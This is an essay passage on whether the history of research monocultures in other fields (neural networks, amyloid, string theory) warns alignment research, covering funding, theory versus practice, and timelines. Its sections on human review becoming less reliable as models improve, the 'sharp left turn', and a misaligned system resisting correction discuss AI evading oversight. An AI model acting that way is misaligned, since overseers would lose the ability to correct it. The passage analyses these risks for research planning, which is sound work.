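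## How far the historical cases apply to alignment

No earlier field matches alignment closely. Alignment researchers get feedback on some questions almost as fast as phage geneticists did, but on others they get as little as string theorists do. The table compares alignment with a well-placed and a badly placed case on five features.

| Feature | Well placed | Badly placed | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
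| Feedback | Phage genetics: results in a day or two | String theory: no decisive test | Fast on current models, none on far more capable ones |
| Independent funders | Speech recognition: IBM paid after Bell Laboratories stopped | Symbolic AI: ARPA supplied about 75% of American money | One dominant donor, plus companies that fund their own teams |
| Refuge for rivals | Dormant viruses: Lwoff's laboratory in Paris | Backpropagation: few network researchers left by 1974 | A few small groups |
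| Cost of a rival | Quantum gravity: mostly salaries | Alzheimer's: large drug trials | Low for theory, high for work on the best models |
| Later correction | Neural networks: a full recovery | Alzheimer's: too late for many patients | Uncertain, perhaps impossible |

### Feedback, money and refuges

A company can train a model in a new way and soon see whether it follows instructions better, but people can only report the faults they notice. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) describes a future model that helps run a business and might propose a very complicated series of actions and code. Nobody understands the plan well enough to tell the owner whether it breaks any laws.

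Human review of a model's plans can become less reliable as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a model's plans are harmful and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, so they record harm in 9% of plans and miss it in 1%. A stronger model produces harmful plans 20% of the time, but reviewers catch only three in ten. They now record harm in 6% of plans and miss it in 14%, so the model looks safer although it is more dangerous. Alzheimer's research differed in this respect, because its trials were slow but better drugs did not make patients' memories harder to test.

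Counting each AI company as a separate funder makes funding look more varied than in the 1960s, but it probably overstates the companies' independence, because they sell similar products and need similar things from their models. Many drug companies paid for Alzheimer's research, yet most of their trials targeted amyloid.

Rival approaches have some support, such as the ILIAD conference that Wentworth praised, but it is fragile. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, a researcher whom MIRI once supported wrote that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach like MIRI's was doomed. The same researcher blamed some of MIRI's trouble on poor organisation and too little attention to earlier work, which are problems with the institute rather than its theory. A similar inference hurt neural network research after the leading American groups gave up on it.

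Keeping fifty theorists at work would cost $10 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. That is about 6% of what Coefficient Giving says it spent on technical AI safety in 2025. A rival approach that requires training or inspecting the best models would cost far more and would also need a company's permission.

The harder problem is choosing whom to fund, since good theoretical work may go years without producing anything a funder can evaluate. One commenter suggested forecasting how much MIRI would like a piece of research five years later, and funding whatever scored above average. That would give funders a criterion, but it would also make one institute's taste the standard for everyone. Another commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, and thought that persisting with stuck approaches had probably wasted as much effort as choosing easy problems.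 A funder who wants variety would therefore have to support several kinds of theory.

### The same history read two ways

The history can be read as favouring people who study the theory of goals and agents. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes a press profile of Yann LeCun that describes neural networks, when he took them up, as "practically a dead field" that scientists considered taboo. The few who persisted were right, and the theorists could be in the same position today, with little support because their problem is hard and their results are slow. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* says that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition, and that most of the field lost this ambition when it turned to training enormous networks. But it also says that the earlier scientists did not succeed, which a sceptic could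 take as a reason to expect more failure.

A commenter under Wentworth's post drew the opposite comparison. For years, some language and vision researchers argued that neural networks learned only the surface of intelligence. They said the networks had syntax without meaning, or no model of the world, so making them larger was not progress. Later results undermined that view. Practical alignment work may likewise look shallow to theorists but turn out to have been progress on the hard problem.

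Wentworth replied that he could accept most work in a field being bad, but that in alignment the most popular work is bad. He proposed asking whether research would still matter once people had solved the rest of the problem in ways nobody can yet predict. The commenter answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and an early paper on scaling laws went almost unnoticed. At the time, nobody could tell whether a program that wrote stories about unicorns was a step towards general intelligence or a passing amusement, and interpretability might be equally hard to judge now. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, saying it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

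Alignment theorists resemble the connectionists in that they are few and other researchers often dismiss them. But their method, which starts from logic and ideal reasoners, is closer to that of symbolic AI, which lost to connectionism. Their marginal position may also be recent. In 2023 Aschenbrenner complained that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models, and less than two years later Wentworth made nearly the reverse complaint.

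Both comparisons also overlook a difference in the available evidence. Rosenblatt could demonstrate a machine that learned, whereas theorists of agency have theorems but no comparable demonstration. Later systems refuted claims made by sceptics of neural networks, but the theorists' main claim is about systems more capable than any researchers have been able to test.

Some evidence could still help decide between the readings. Wentworth's research relies on the idea that different systems learning about the same world will form much the same concepts. Researchers can test this by training two networks separately, finding how one represents a concept, and using that to predict how the other does. Commenters disagreed about how much a success would prove. One cited an experiment in which different networks' representations stayed similar even on unfamiliar data, while another doubted that such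 agreement would let anyone choose an advanced model's goals. A more demanding test would use a concept identified this way to change what a model pursues, then check whether the change survives further training. If the change survived, and practical researchers had no equally good method, that would be strong evidence for funding theory.

Practical researchers could take a method that works on a weak model and apply it unchanged to a series of stronger ones. If the method got worse gradually, with small failures before large ones, that would favour the second reading, because people would have time to repair it. If it passed every test and then failed suddenly, the theorists' worry would look justified. Aschenbrenner recommends a related approach, looking for methods that do not depend on human supervision and trying them on current models. One such method searches inside a model for a signal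 that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, without anyone labelling which is true. The signal might track truth, but it might also track what a particular person would say, which can also differ between a statement and its negation.

A failure on one side would not prove the other side right. For example, practical methods could fail at high capability when theoretical work had still produced nothing better.

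### A division of the problem cannot fail a trial

Unlike the amyloid hypothesis, which made claims that drug trials could contradict, the division of alignment into choosing a goal and getting a model to adopt it can only be more or less useful. People who accept this division can still hold opposite theories about each part. Sharing a division therefore narrows a field less than sharing a theory does, which weakens the warning from history in one way.

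It also strengthens the warning, which seems to be the more important effect. If work on one part fails, researchers can try another method on the same part without ever questioning how the problem was divided. Generative linguists could similarly repair a rule and keep their framing. In Kuhn's account, anomalies end a period of narrow research, but it is hard to say what would count as an anomaly for a way of dividing a problem.

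Dividing a problem can also hide a difficulty in how the parts interact. Around 2018 Christiano proposed building a capable system out of many copies of a model that imitates people, reasoning that if each copy is safe, the combination may be safe too. In *What just happened?*, Ngo broadly agrees with Yudkowsky's objection that this moves the hard part into the interactions among the copies. If so, the combined system could be unsafe even if each copy is safe.

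Most ways of dividing alignment also assume that it can be solved. A reader of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* challenged this, arguing that people, countries and other animals have conflicting interests, so no system could be aligned with all of them. This reader saw slowing or stopping AI development as the neglected alternative, and argued that talk of solving alignment encourages companies to continue. Another reader replied that a system aligned with almost any ordinary person would still be an acceptable outcome for humanity. This addresses the conflicting interests but does not show that anyone can align a system with even one person. So it is reasonable to treat solvability as another shared assumption that some people should be paid to question.

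### Companies with products

University hiring committees strongly influenced who worked on string theory. In alignment, companies now have much of that influence, and their customers complain when a model visibly misbehaves. This gives companies a strong reason to fix such faults, so the string theory case is a weaker warning about them.

Commercial incentives strengthen the historical warning about monocultures for failures that users cannot see. Ngo writes that OpenAI's early work on human feedback was hard to distinguish from what a "prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have done. If the same research improves the product and counts as safety work, good sales are weak evidence that it solved the safety problem. Research that would help only with alignment lacks that commercial support. Companies can support unfashionable ideas, as IBM did with statistical speech recognition, but that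 idea also promised a product.

Commercial money can disappear quickly as well. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the current boom with the one in expert systems, 1980s programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Commercial potential drives such booms, but the busts that follow also reduce research funding. A fall in AI companies' income could shrink their alignment teams even if the teams' work was good. It might also slow AI development and give researchers more time, so the overall effect on safety is unclear. Alignment research would be less vulnerable to such a fall if more of its funding came from outside the industry.

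### When there may be only a few years

Backpropagation was revived twelve years after Werbos's thesis, and the alternatives to the amyloid hypothesis were neglected for longer. If AI systems that people cannot supervise arrive within a few years, a neglected idea may never be revisited. That makes neglect more harmful, but it also makes the usual remedy of starting new research programmes less useful, because they may finish too late.

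Some researchers argue for concentrating on what already works. One commenter under Wentworth's post reasoned that if five years or less remain, new ideas outside current machine learning have little chance of adoption, because the industry will not change direction quickly. Aschenbrenner similarly compares trying to reverse-engineer networks to doing fundamental physics research to make a nuclear reactor safe two hours before someone starts it. He expects experiments to solve alignment because experiments, rather than theory, produced nearly all the progress in deep learning.

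This argument supports spending less on slow research, but not ending it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that theory will have enough time to help, and that practical work helps equally whether time is short or long. Adding a theorist is then better than adding a practical researcher if, given enough time, the theorist would contribute more than about 3.3 times as much (1/0.3). With hundreds of people already doing practical work, the first few theorists in a promising area could plausibly contribute that much. If the chance is only 5%, they would have to contribute more than 20 times as much, which is much harder to believe.

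Alignment methods that work now may also stop working. Aschenbrenner says companies commonly plan to extend human supervision as far as possible with help from AI, then use roughly aligned systems to do alignment research. He thinks this is the most plausible plan, but says it should be "Plan B or Plan E" because it is unambitious and feels too much like improvising. He also isn't confident that progress will be slow enough for people to solve problems as they arise.

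AI might also speed up theoretical work. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might settle a precise conjecture about agents in days. It would probably help less with deciding which conjectures matter for alignment, and theorists still disagree about that.

### Mistakes that appear after deployment

Researchers eventually returned to neural networks, statistical language models and the rivals to the amyloid hypothesis. The delays did harm, above all to Alzheimer's patients, but later researchers could still correct the mistakes. Alignment may be different if a badly aligned system becomes powerful enough to resist correction.

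Nate Soares of MIRI describes a scenario he calls the "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes generally capable and its abilities carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour does. Methods that kept it aligned may then break. If so, years of good results on weaker systems would be poor evidence about the systems that matter most, and a field that had relied on one approach could discover its mistake too late to try another. This would make the warning against research monocultures much stronger for alignment than for any of the historical cases.

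The opposing case is that AI has advanced more gradually than some early theorists expected. Ngo, despite his criticisms, grants in *What just happened?* that Christiano was right to predict a much slower rise than Yudkowsky did. Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn from small failures. LeCun argued in 2017 that engineers usually build things before anyone has a theory of them, and pointed out that the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Boilers exploded in the meantime, but engineers could examine the wreckage and build safer ones. Alignment researchers can rely on learning this way only if the early failures are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice.
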